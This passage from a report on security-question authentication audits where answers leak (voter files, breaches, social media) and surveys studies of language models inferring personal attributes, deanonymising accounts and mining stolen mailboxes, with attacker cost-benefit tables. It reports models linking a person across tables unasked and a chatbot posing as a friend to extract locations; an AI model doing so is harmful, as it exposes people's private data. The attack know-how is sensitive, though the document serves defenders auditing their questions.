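Other sources fill some of the gaps. The Texas voter file, which cost about $1,100 for the whole state, included previous names. Obituaries name spouses and children, and property records help trace people who have moved. Free genealogy sites now do much of the matching for anyone. In a test by Banking Exchange, a volunteer entered a name and state on one such site and found their maiden name, past addresses and possible relatives, including both parents and two grandparents.

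### Social media, mailboxes and stolen answers

Social media contains many answers that are missing from registers. People post about childhood pets, old schools, favorite teams and how they met their spouses, and birthday greetings can reveal a date of birth even when the profile hides it. Staying off social media gives only partial protection because relatives post too. If a man's uncle on his mother's side has a public profile, the uncle's surname is probably the mother's maiden name.

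A stolen list of security answers is the most direct source, because it contains what the user typed, including the spelling and any false answers. The intruder in Sarah Palin's account knew the right fact but had to try several wordings. A copy of her stored answer would have shown him the exact one. Yahoo disclosed in December 2016 that intruders had taken data from more than a billion accounts in 2013, in some cases including unencrypted security questions and answers. It later said the theft had affected all three billion of its accounts. Such a list, like the leaked dating-site file that Golla and Dürmuth studied, endangers accounts at any other company that asks the same questions.

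A mail archive can contain the answer to almost any security question in common use. It may include loan statements, frequent flyer numbers, delivery notices to old addresses, and years of family messages about pets, schools and holidays. It also records many of the experiences that friends might use in a shared-memory challenge. Correspondents have copies of the same messages, so someone's answers can leak from her sister's mailbox even if she protects her own.

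Password-stealing malware copies the data saved in an infected computer's browser, and criminals trade it in files called logs. A log can contain names, addresses and phone numbers that the browser stored to fill in forms. It may also contain the user's email password, which could give the attacker the whole mail archive.

Thefts from a single mailbox or home computer rarely appear in official breach counts, because notification laws apply to organizations. The record is incomplete even for organizations. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 36 US states require companies to report breaches to a state agency, but only 21 publish the reports. Some published entries omit the type of data stolen.

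### Large breaches since 2024

Most American adults have probably had personal data exposed in a breach. Fox News' *Why last year's breach is this year's identity fraud* cites a survey by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit, in which 80% of consumers had received at least one breach notice in the previous 12 months. For an audit, the kind of data exposed matters more than the number of notices.

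The largest recent breaches in health care mostly help an attacker get as far as the security questions. The 2024 breach of Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, affected 192.7 million people. A January 2025 attack on Conduent, a contractor for state agencies and health programs, affected at least 15.4 million people in Texas alone, according to Fox News' *Conduent data breach hits millions across multiple states*. In May 2026, attackers took data on 15 million people from DentaQuest, which administers dental and vision benefits, according to eSecurity Planet's *DentaQuest Breach Affects 15 Million in Largest US Health Data Breach* (2026). The Conduent and DentaQuest data included Social Security numbers and health information, so an insurer that asks callers about past treatment may be asking for information that has already leaked.

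In July 2024 AT&T disclosed that hackers had stolen call and text records for about 109 million customer accounts. The records showed which numbers customers had contacted and when, but not the content of messages. Someone with these records could use them to answer a phone company's question about recently dialed numbers, or to see who a person talks to most.

In April 2026 attackers broke into Canvas, a learning platform used by schools and universities, and took course names, enrollment information and private messages. Someone could use this data to answer security questions about a person's schools and teachers. The attackers claimed to have data on 275 million users, but Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found only about 18,400 people confirmed in public filings. Instructure, Canvas's owner, says the platform has more than 30 million users. Instructure paid the attackers to return and destroy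 the data, but it can't be sure they kept no copy.

A breach at IDScan, which checks identity documents for car rental companies and shops, became public in September 2026. Help Net Security's *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web* (2026) reports that the journalist Brian Krebs found a criminal marketplace offering more than 153 million scanned licenses and 3 million travel documents. He verified the data by looking up his own record and those of people who had consented. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the company's filing lists 13 million people. A license scan typically shows a date of birth and a home address, and a passport scan usually shows a place of birth.

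### An audit of five questions

The table applies the audit to three security questions and two credit-file questions.

| Question | Where the answer is already written down | Could the fact change? |
|---|---|---|
| What is your mother's maiden name? | Birth, marriage and voter records; obituaries and family trees; relatives' profiles; broker files; stolen answer lists | No |
| In what city were you born? | Birth records; passport scans; social media profiles; family mail; stolen answer lists | No |
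| What was your first pet's name? | Childhood photographs and captions; family messages; stolen answer lists | No |
| On which of these streets have you lived? | Credit and broker files; property and voter records; license scans; delivery emails | No, although moving adds another address |
| Which company holds your car loan? | Credit files; the lender's emails and statements | Yes, if the customer refinances or repays the loan |

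The next step is to estimate how many customers each source covers. For the mother's maiden name, we can start with the Texas study. Suppose a bank's customers resemble the people in those birth records, and the attacker has three tries. If the single-name results are right, the attacker knows the answer for 29.8% of customers and guesses common surnames for the rest, succeeding about 2% of the time. The attacker's overall success rate is then 29.8% + 70.2% × 2%, or about 31%. Even if a fifth of the single names were wrong, it would be about 25%. These figures leave out every other source in the first row, so the bank should drop the question.

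City of birth is no safer, because it appears in many of the same family records and a stranger can often guess it without research if the city is large.

No government register or credit bureau routinely records the name of a first pet, so its safety depends on what customers and their relatives have posted. The verifier can measure this by searching for the answers of a sample of customers who give permission. A small sample can be falsely reassuring. If the searchers find none of 100 customers' answers, the share of all customers whose answers can be found this way could still be about 3%, which is higher than a stranger's success rate from guessing popular names. The search also cannot count answers that are in private mailboxes or in lists stolen from other companies.

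The verifier should assume that anyone who buys broker data can answer the street question. Removing streets that appear in known leaks would not help for long, since property records and other broker files also list people's streets.

The car loan question is the hardest of the five for an attacker who has only public records, and the only one whose answer a customer can change. To change it, the customer has to take out a new loan or pay off the old one, and the credit file usually keeps listing the closed loan for years. A new lender will normally also report its loan to the credit bureaus and email the customer about it.

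## What language models can infer from a person's posts

Attribute inference means deducing a personal fact, such as place of birth, from text that does not state it. A customer who has never posted the answer to a security question may still have posted enough for a stranger to work it out, so an audit of written sources misses some of what an attacker can learn.

### How weak cues combine

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal details from text. In its opening example, a Reddit user complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, "waiting for a hook turn". Drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city from that one comment. In another example, someone from Ohio remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six, which is enough to calculate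 their current age.

Several cues together can often reveal a fact that no single cue does. Suppose a woman never names a town in her posts but uses the word "ginnel" for an alley, which suggests northern England and leaves perhaps 200 towns. In another post she says she misses a bakery that had branches in 12 of them. Years later she mentions that her school closed at lunchtime on Fridays, as schools did in only two of the 12. If a security question asks where she was born and allows three tries, an attacker can try both towns. The attack still fails if her family moved there after she was born, since the cues show where she grew up. If that is true of one such person in four, the attack works 75% of the time.

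A patient person with a search engine could take all of these steps, but a language model already has much of the background knowledge and can apply it to a whole posting history at once.

Staab and colleagues tested language models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The researchers first read the comments themselves and recorded what they could establish about each person's age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, income, current location and place of birth. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for difficult cases, whereas the models received only the comments. GPT-4, the best of nine models, matched the researchers' answer with its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was right for 86.2% of current locations and 92.7% of birthplaces, but only 62.5% of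 incomes.

Human labelling of the profiles took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in under half an hour for about $20, or 4 cents a person.

### Profilers that work through whole histories

Later systems divide the work among several model-driven programs, or agents. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, which has separate agents for planning, collecting posts, extracting facts and resolving contradictions. It does not need a list of attributes to look for. Running on GPT-4, it produced an average of 86 facts per person for a group of very active Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of these facts against the users' comments and agreed with every one that AutoProfiler had given a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5, about 98% of the total. They could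 not check whether the facts were true, because nobody knew who the users were.

Researchers cannot easily publish real people's comments alongside their private details, so many comparisons use an artificial collection, SynthPAI. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) introduced it, with 7,823 comments from 300 invented people and human-verified labels. Readers could not tell the comments from real ones. On this collection, Du and colleagues report that AutoProfiler identified 92.0% of birthplaces with GPT-4 and 94.8% with GPT-5.

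The most recent of these profilers, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), also shows which posts it inferred a fact from. It turns each person's posting history into a network of facts and connections, each linked to the post it came from. One invented user writes about "counting every yuan on essentials", working while in college, and having no money for hobbies. GraphProfiler connects the three posts and infers a low income.

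On SynthPAI, GraphProfiler succeeded 86.7% of the time over the eight attributes, compared with 88.3% for AutoProfiler and 88.7% for the 2023 method of giving a model all the text at once. For place of birth, GraphProfiler and the 2023 method both scored 92%, and AutoProfiler scored 100%. All three ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The elaborate designs did not improve overall accuracy here, so most of the attack's power seems to come from the language model itself, which anyone can rent.

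Khan and colleagues also tested the methods on 93,591 comments from 208 real Reddit users, after removing comments that directly disclosed age or sex. GraphProfiler was right 84.6% of the time. The 2023 method was right 92.1% of the time but failed on seven users whose histories were too long for the model. AutoProfiler completed only 144 of the 208 users. Random guessing would get sex right about half the time, and neither age nor sex is much use as a secret. The test didn't cover place of birth, so the real-world evidence on that is still the much smaller set of labels from 2023.

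The revealing comments made up a small part of each user's history. GraphProfiler drew its evidence from a median of 2.6% of a user's comments for age and 3.1% for sex, or about 12 to 14 comments in a history of 450, the average in this test. A model given only those comments still recovered 51.9% of the attributes, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random comments.

### What counts as a correct answer

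A bank that asks for a customer's city of birth will reject "Switzerland", but a profiling study may accept it. Khan and colleagues accept a correct country or region when the label is a city, and they accept an age range that contains the true age. Staab and colleagues are stricter, and count "Ohio" separately as less precise when the label is "Cleveland, Ohio". But their labels record only what the comments revealed, so a country is enough when the label names only a country. Neither figure of about 92% is therefore the rate at which a model would get past a password reset page.

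For *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) created 50 artificial social media users with 500 posts and 1,569 images, based on patterns in real accounts. Only 8% of the leaked facts were explicit, and 63.4% could be inferred only by combining several posts, such as a delivery screenshot showing part of a map and a photo of a nearby restaurant. Their profiling system, Argus, got 71% of the leaked facts right at some level of detail. Its score fell to 60% when vague answers, such as a city instead of a street address, received only partial credit.

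Argus was also tested without the part that checks each guess against the evidence. The share of answers that were right at some level rose to 74%, while the score for detail fell to 57%. A system can therefore raise the first figure by making broader guesses, but those guesses would be useless against a bank that wants an exact answer.

Even a coarse inference can help an attacker. For some countries, knowing a person's country makes their city much easier to guess, as Google's figures for Korean speakers showed. In the Texas study, working out many mothers' maiden names took little more than a surname, an approximate age and a home county. A profiler can estimate the age and county from someone's posts, though the attacker still has to match the account to a named person.

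Place of birth is the only one of the eight attributes in these tests that is a common security question. Current location is related to the credit-file question about past streets, but the tests cover only the town or region. None of the tests covers a first pet, a mother's maiden name or a favourite teacher, and inference probably works less well on these. Dialect and shop names can point to a region because people there share them, but writing style doesn't reveal a pet's name, so the name has to appear somewhere in the record. A language model can still find it in a caption from years ago and, if the person has had several pets, use other posts to work out which came first.

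### Leakage, reading and luck

A high score in one of these studies can mean that people's posts reveal a great deal, that the model reads well, or that the answers are easy to guess. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, separates the three:

accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses

The leakage rate is the share of all questions whose answers the record states or logically implies. It depends on what people have published and not on who reads it. Reading accuracy is the share of those answerable questions that a particular model gets right. Lucky guesses are correct answers that the record neither states nor logically implies, measured as a share of all questions.

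In the 2023 Reddit study, the labellers recorded a place of birth for only 50 of the 520 profiles, and were reasonably sure of 41. GPT-4 got 38 of those 41 right, which is the 92.7%. If we take the labellers' judgement as the test of what the comments supported, the leakage rate was 41 out of 520, or 7.9%, and the reading accuracy was 92.7%. Multiplying the two gives 7.3%, the share of all 520 people whose birthplace the model demonstrably found by reading.

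This leakage rate may not hold elsewhere. Many of the profiles had five comments or fewer, and someone with hundreds would reveal more, but the researchers chose forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The SynthPAI comparison is also selective because it covers only 700 labelled facts about 269 people, about a third of the 2,152 there would be if all eight attributes were labelled for each person.

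Suppose a bank allows ten tries at a customer's city of birth. The table compares the bank's test, which requires an attacker to name the city, with a study's test, which accepts the country. The 7% comes from Google's figure for ten guesses at a city, and the other inputs are assumptions.

| | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate | 20% | 60% |
| Reading accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Found by reading (the product of the two) | 18% | 57% |
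| Chance of guessing right when the posts do not settle it | 7% | 80% |
| Lucky guesses, as a share of all customers | 80% × 7% = 5.6% | 40% × 80% = 32% |
| Accuracy | 23.6% | 89% |

With the same posts, the same model scores 89% in the study but would get an attacker into 23.6% of the accounts. That is still more than three times the 7% an attacker would get into with ten blind guesses, so the bank should drop the question.

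A model that read posts perfectly would raise the attacker's success rate only from 23.6% to 25.6%. With the current model, the rate would rise to about 40% if posts revealed the city for 40% of customers instead of 20%. A designer therefore learns more from measuring how much the verifier's own customers reveal in their posts than from following the latest benchmark scores.

Guessing can account for a large part of a published score. Al Ameen used a bank of 97 questions about 16 invented people and guessed each person's answers from the most common answer among the other 15, without reading anything. The guesses were fully correct for 52.7% of the answers that could be scored. A similar test on 16 invented companies gave 26.0%. In earlier work, several language models had read the same people's records. Even when an answer counted as correct if any one model got it right, the models got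 only 8 to 256 more of the 1,515 answers right than guessing did, depending on the version of the records.

Reading accuracy is also hard to measure, because someone has to decide which answers the record supports. Al Ameen avoided this problem by planting 235 facts in articles about the invented companies. Four language models recovered between 51% and 73% of the facts, although the articles stated them plainly. Some of the shortfall came from answers that the scoring program could not match to the true value.

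The formula does not handle suggestive cues well. A dialect word makes some towns more likely without proving any of them, so the formula counts a correct answer based on it as a lucky guess. Such cues still help an attacker with three tries, and a better model could use them to guess well above the rate for popular answers. Attackers could therefore exceed the 25.6% calculated for perfect reading.

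A verifier can avoid most of these problems by running its own test on customers who give permission. A language model reads their public posts and makes as many guesses as the reset page allows, and the verifier checks the guesses using the page's own matching rules. Guessing the most popular answers for the same customers gives a baseline, and the difference between the two success rates measures how much the posts help. The test also counts answers that the model infers from posts that never state them, which a search for the answer itself would miss.

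### Deleting, rewriting and adding posts

Removing names, places and dates from the text only partly protects against these inferences. When Staab and colleagues removed them with a commercial anonymisation tool and ran GPT-4 again, its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, even though the tool had masked every place name it detected. Across all attributes, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the facts that human labellers had found easiest, but by less than 8 points for the hardest, which depended on indirect context.

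Khan and colleagues suggest a more precise approach, deleting only the posts that gave the fact away. They tested it on users whose attributes GraphProfiler had inferred correctly. After all the posts it had relied on were deleted, GraphProfiler still inferred the attributes correctly 73.3% of the time on real Reddit histories and 66.4% of the time on SynthPAI. Deleting the same number of random posts left those rates at 88.3% and 80.9%, so choosing the right posts lowered each rate by about 15 more points.

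Al Ameen shows how such duplication defeats deletion. The data included two facts about each of 16 invented people, their number of children and their email provider, and each fact was recorded twice. Deleting one record of each fact left all 32 facts recoverable. Deleting both records stopped the analysis program from reading any of them, but guessing the most common answer still got 22 right.

Rewriting can hide a fact without leaving a gap in the text. Al Ameen replaced planted company facts with true but vaguer statements, for example changing "Board of directors" to "its senior governance". Four language models found between 114 and 158 of the 188 facts before the change. Afterwards, three found none and the fourth found one. This was an easy case because each fact appeared in only one place, whereas a mother's maiden name may appear in a dozen, many of them posts by relatives.

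Language models can also rewrite text to disguise personal details. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) includes a step in which a model explains how a reader could guess a detail and marks the words that support the guess. In *AgentStealth*, Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rewrite text on the user's device, so the user doesn't have to send private text to a cloud service. They trained it both to disguise details and to infer them, then used its inferences to improve its rewriting. They report a 12.3% improvement in anonymisation over earlier methods and a 6.8% improvement in how well the text kept its meaning and readability. A model trained this way learns to hide the cues it can recognise, but a stronger model may notice others.

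Messages written by an AI assistant can also reveal private facts about the user. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five models as personalised assistants on routine communication tasks. Recipients could infer private facts from the replies more often than the replies disclosed them directly, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Instructions to protect privacy reduced these leaks but did not eliminate them. An attacker can also draw out personal information through conversation. In a simulation by Staab and colleagues, a chatbot posing as a friendly conversation partner worked out simulated users' locations about 60% of the time, although the users had instructions not to reveal them.

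Adding false or irrelevant material is another option, but random noise gives little protection. When Du and colleagues replaced a tenth of each SynthPAI user's comments with other people's, AutoProfiler's accuracy dropped only slightly.

Planned decoys work better, at least against the program they target. Al Ameen tested them on the private activity logs of 16 invented people. A simple statistical program used the logs to estimate when each person usually woke up and went to sleep. One defence deleted a few records per person, and another added about 14 fake searches per person at chosen hours. A second program, which the defences were not designed to fool, then analysed the same logs. The table shows how many of the 32 answers each program got right.

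| Change to the logs | Program the defence targeted | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 |
| Planned deletions | 13 | 15 |
| Planned fake searches | 11 | 18 |

The fake searches made the second program more accurate. The first program used the most common hour of each day's first and last activity, which a cluster of searches at 4 a.m. can change completely. The second used the median, which shifts less, and in some cases the fake searches moved it closer to the truth. A user who plans decoys against one model therefore cannot assume they will work against the model an attacker chooses.

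The vaguer company statements worked against all four language models because they removed the only source of each fact. Deleting or rewriting text can also protect an answer if the change reaches every copy, but a user cannot edit relatives' posts or recall an archive someone has already downloaded. A verifier has even less control over what its customers and their families publish, so it should not count on these defences to keep a security question safe.

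## Assembling one person's record from many sources

In the profiling tests, language models worked on posts that researchers had already collected. An attacker at a bank's reset page starts with a customer's name and perhaps some breached data, and must first find what that customer has written, including anything posted under another name. That search used to take an investigator hours, and the effort required protected most people's scattered accounts even though they were public.

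### Linking a name to a pseudonymous account

Deanonymisation means working out who is behind an anonymous record or an account with a made-up name. Older methods needed structured data, such as two lists of film ratings. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can do it with ordinary posts.

Their first experiment used an agent, here a language model that can search the web and choose its own next step. The researchers picked 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, and the agent then tried to work out who the person was. It named the right person for 226 users (67%) and the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for 86. Its precision, the share of its answers that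 were right, was 90%. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers, with 90% precision. Many of the career posts were about software work in general and mentioned no employer or project.

The second experiment started from a known person and looked for their account, which is closer to what an attacker needs for a recovery question. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, and removed direct identifiers from the accounts. Every one of the 987 people had an account in the pool. The attack had four stages:

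1. Extract: a model turns each LinkedIn profile and each user's posts into a short biography.
2. Search: software scores how similar the biographies are and keeps the 100 accounts closest to each person.
3. Reason: one model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the pair.
4. Calibrate: the stronger model gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker drops matches below a chosen cut-off.

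A higher cut-off raises precision but lowers recall, the share of people whose account the attacker correctly finds. The table compares the attack with an older method, adapted from a 2008 attack on Netflix ratings to compare 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
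| Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The search stage was good at narrowing 89,000 accounts to 100, but often did not rank the right one first. Reasoning helped most at 99% precision, where it raised recall tenfold. With reasoning, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% with a million candidates, though they tested nothing near that size.

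The researchers say a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues but take hours to do so, while the models make the work cheap. They do not claim that the models outperform a human expert. They also doubt that AI companies can reliably block such attacks, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested how few clues a model needs to identify someone. They repeated the Netflix attack with 1,000 users, giving the attacker a few of each target's ratings with some of the stars and dates altered. With only two ratings, GPT-5 identified the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the older method, or 60.2% with a looser match on dates. Claude 4.5 did worse than the older method, at 53.3%. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time, so a model's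 advantage, if it has one, is largest when clues are scarce.

Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 search histories from a file that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They had chosen histories with recurring places, jobs or interests and excluded those in which people searched for their own names. The agent produced 10 identities that the researchers could confirm from public evidence.

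Models sometimes link records without being asked to. In another test by the same researchers, a user requested a routine analysis of two small tables that had one person in common. Claude 4.5 identified that person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in at most 25%. Telling the models to protect privacy nearly stopped this but made the analysis somewhat worse. Such an instruction gives a verifier little protection, because an attacker who runs the model can leave it out.

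### How many customers an attacker could link

The Hacker News figures probably overstate the risk to an average bank customer. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues warn that their profiles are easier to identify than most.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify all the participants in 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, which the AI company Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. They found 43 matches that passed their checks, or 3.4%, a less encouraging result for an attacker. The true rate could be higher or lower, because nobody outside the company can confirm who the participants were.

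Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, so the correct identities were known. The five best model configurations named the right person 47% to 48% of the time. Once the person's name appeared in a search result, the models identified the person in 91% of cases, so the difficult part was finding the right page. Without web search, three models still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training, so someone who takes down an old page may still be identifiable.

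People who have written more are much easier to match across sources. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' comments in one film forum to their comments in others. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Writing style is a weak substitute for such details unless the attacker has collected writing samples in advance. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether an agent could identify who wrote news articles. When the agent searched the web for 20 possible authors, the real one was among them 1.2% of the time. With a database of authors and sample articles, this rose to 78.1%.

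Many customers also have no pseudonymous account to find, and every search for one is a chance to pick a stranger's. Suppose a share π of customers have an account, the attacker finds the right one for a share r of them, and the attacker picks a wrong account for a share w of all customers. Then:

precision = πr / (πr + w)

Suppose an attacker correctly matches 45% of the customers who have an account and wrongly matches 0.5% of all customers. If every customer has an account, precision, the share of matches that are correct, is 99%. If only one customer in 100 has one, precision falls to 47%, because 10,000 customers yield 45 correct matches and 50 wrong ones. An attacker can improve precision by raising the cut-off for accepting a match. Lermen and colleagues tested their attack on Reddit histories that they had split in two. They estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match,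 the attack would still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

Someone attacking a reset page can tolerate more mistakes than that. Publishing a wrong match could ruin a stranger's reputation, but using one here results in only a few wrong answers on one account.

In the earlier example, a bank allows ten tries at a customer's city of birth, and an attacker succeeds 23.6% of the time with the customer's posts and 7% of the time by guessing. If the attacker can link 45% of customers to their posts, the overall success rate is 0.45 × 23.6% + 0.55 × 7%, or 14.5%. If linking works for only 3.4%, the rate is 7.6%, hardly better than guessing. This calculation assumes all posts are pseudonymous, but many people post under their own names.

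### Building a profile from a name

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what an agent can find about someone from their name and their employer or university. The researchers recruited 30 computer scientists, ran their agent on each, and checked every fact by hand. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found an average of 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct, in about 21 minutes and for less than $3. Human experts took 18 minutes and made no mistakes, but found only 15 facts.

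Academics leave unusually full public records, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. Using a different model, the agent found 68 valid facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of what it reported. For one volunteer, it combined location tags and restaurant posts from two cities to work out a weekly commute, where the family home was, and roughly how much money the person had to spend, none of which appeared in any single post. Three-quarters of the volunteers learned that someone had published information about them without their consent.

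Most of the facts about the computer scientists concerned achievements, online accounts and careers. These would help answer a question about a first employer or university, but would be of little use for one about a first pet.

A common name makes this kind of search harder because the results mix up several people, but a photograph helps to separate them. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (Atzori, Calò and colleagues) describes SODA ADVANCE, a tool that starts from a name and a photo. It collects public data from Facebook, LinkedIn and Instagram, uses face recognition to check that the profiles show the same person, and merges them into one record. The paper's example record contains a city, a date of birth and a university.

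Atzori and colleagues tried the tool on 100 consenting people and used the profiles to judge whether passwords were too closely tied to their owners' lives. Most of the language models they tested judged passwords better with the fuller profiles. The study did not test recovery questions, where the same data would be more dangerous because a city or date of birth may be the entire answer rather than just a hint towards a password.

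### Mailboxes and malware logs

An attacker who has stolen a mailbox doesn't need to link accounts or search the web. The remaining obstacle is the mailbox's size, since few thieves would read 20 years of mail to find a dog's name.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, tested how well language models can do that reading. They used about half a million emails belonging to 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. Without human help, the model also found evidence that an executive was having an affair with another employee.

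The second finding matters more for personal questions. A scanner can look for text formatted like a card number, but the word "Biscuit" has no format that identifies it as the name of a first pet. A reader has to work out, often from several messages, who is writing, which dog they mean and when the family owned it.

The conventional tool processed the whole collection for $1.50. The cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100, or only 40 to 67 cents per employee, at 2025 prices.

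Researchers now build tests of this skill to improve personal assistants. *P-ContextBench* (2026) scatters 10,088 facts about 100 invented people through messages and calendar entries. *HippoCamp* (2026) tests whether an agent can build a profile of a computer's owner from the files on it, and *Lost in the Request* (2026) includes questions about a person's own email archive. An assistant that does well on these tests would work equally well for a thief who had a copy of the files.

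A malware log contains less text than a mailbox, but it can directly link accounts that belong to the same person. If it lists the owner's name alongside the usernames for their bank, their mailbox and an anonymous forum account, a model doesn't have to infer the connection.

### Personal AI agents

People increasingly let AI agents answer their mail, plan their travel and shop for them. Such an agent has access to much of what an attacker would want, and may also keep a record of the user's habits. Someone who takes over the agent's account could ask it for the user's first school. A company that offers such an agent should not let anyone recover the account with a personal question, since one correct answer could expose the answers to all the others.

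An agent can also reveal facts about its user without a break-in, because outside services see what it asks them to do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, created 1,000 invented users and had an agent carry out travel, health, shopping and career tasks for them. Four language models tried to infer 17 attributes of each user from the agent's requests and the replies. They were right 26% of the time when they saw one task, and 33% when they could connect all four tasks. Guesses made without this data were right 18% of the time.

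These gains were small, and the models almost never recovered the most specific details, getting only 35 of 16,000 identifiers right. For now, an agent's requests are unlikely to reveal someone's maiden name, though they could narrow down the region where the person lives.

Preferences leak more easily. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hostile website can learn about a user from which links the user's agent follows. The reconstructed profiles scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 means complete and free of errors. A defence that hid the agent's choices cut this to 0.39. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that an outsider who deals with a personal agent can infer some of what it remembers without access to its stored records. If an agent keeps choosing vegetarian restaurants,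 for example, its user is probably vegetarian. Security questions about a favourite food or restaurant rely on this kind of fact.

### What an attack costs and earns

Carlini and colleagues describe the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing it. They expect language models to make individually tailored attacks cheap enough to use on many people. For knowledge-based authentication, the number of people at risk depends on how much it costs to research each person's answers.

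For an attack on recovery questions, the expected gain per target is:

gain = s × V − c

Here s is the chance of getting into the account, V is what the attacker earns by getting in, and c is the cost of research. We can take values for s from the first-pet example, in which one customer in ten had posted a revealing photograph. An attacker who looked for such posts succeeded about 11% of the time overall, compared with 2.5% for one who only guessed popular names.

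For c, we use the $3 per person from the study by Chen and colleagues, and assume that this would be enough to find the photograph wherever one exists. If the human experts in that study had kept up their pace, they would have needed about 105 minutes to find as many correct facts as the agent, which would cost $35 at $20 an hour. In the table, we assume that an open account is worth $200 to the attacker, and we ignore fixed costs.

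| | Guessing only | Research by hand | Research by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 2.5% | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Cost of research per target | $0 | $35 | $3 |
| Expected gain, one target | $5 | −$12.50 | $19.50 |
| Expected gain, 100,000 targets | $500,000 | −$1.25 million | $1.95 million |

Research by hand loses money here, and covering 100,000 targets would take 88 people a year. Research by software costs $300,000 and earns almost four times as much as guessing. An attacker with less money can start with a few hundred targets and use the proceeds to research more.

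Because the $200 is a guess, it is more useful to calculate how much an account must be worth before research pays. Research raises the chance of success by 8.75 percentage points, so it pays when 8.75% of the account's value, V, is more than the cost of the research, c. The account must be worth more than $400 if people do the work and more than about $34 if software does. Language models make the most difference for customers whose accounts fall between these two values, because a customer with, say, $50,000 in the bank was already worth researching by hand.

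A verifier can lower s by dropping questions whose answers people post, and lower V by making recovered accounts wait before they can send money. The verifier has little control over c, and the price of running a model of a given quality has been falling. Carlini and colleagues note that a small 2024 model read mail more precisely than the original GPT-4 did at its launch, at a hundredth of the price.

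### The missing end-to-end test

No published study appears to have had a language model research real people, answer their recovery questions and have its answers checked by a real reset page's rules. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) covers a similar subject and uses a set of security questions and answers labelled true or false. But the answers were written for the study, so they cannot show how often an attacker would find a real customer's answers.

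Multiplying the success rates from separate studies is likely to underestimate an attacker's overall success, because the same people tend to be exposed at every step. Someone who posts a great deal is easier to link across sources and more likely to have mentioned a first pet. If linking works for half of all customers and half of all customers have posted the answer to their security question, multiplying gives a success rate of 25%, but the actual rate is 50% if they are the same customers.

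The experiments also provide little evidence of how often criminals work this way, or what they earn from each account. A bank can estimate earnings better from its losses in past account takeovers. It can measure the success rate by extending the test on consenting customers described earlier. The testers would give the model only what a thief would start with, such as a name, an old address and a phone number from a breach, rather than the customer's posts. They would then count how many of the bank's own questions it answers correctly within the permitted tries.

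## Which kinds of knowledge an attacker with the full record cannot supply

A bank that tests its own questions in this way may have to drop several of them and find something else to ask. Choosing more obscure facts won't help much against an attacker with the full record. A designer can judge a possible replacement with five tests:

1. Did anyone ever record it? Receipts, phone logs and other people's messages all count.
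2. Could someone infer it from other records?
3. Can the user replace it after a leak?
4. Does using it reveal it to an eavesdropper or a fake website?
5. Will the real person still remember it when they need it?

An attacker with the full record can give any answer that someone recorded or that the records imply, however well that kind of knowledge does on the other tests. The table ranks eight kinds of knowledge from strongest to weakest against this attacker. The verifier's own copy of an answer does not count as a record here.

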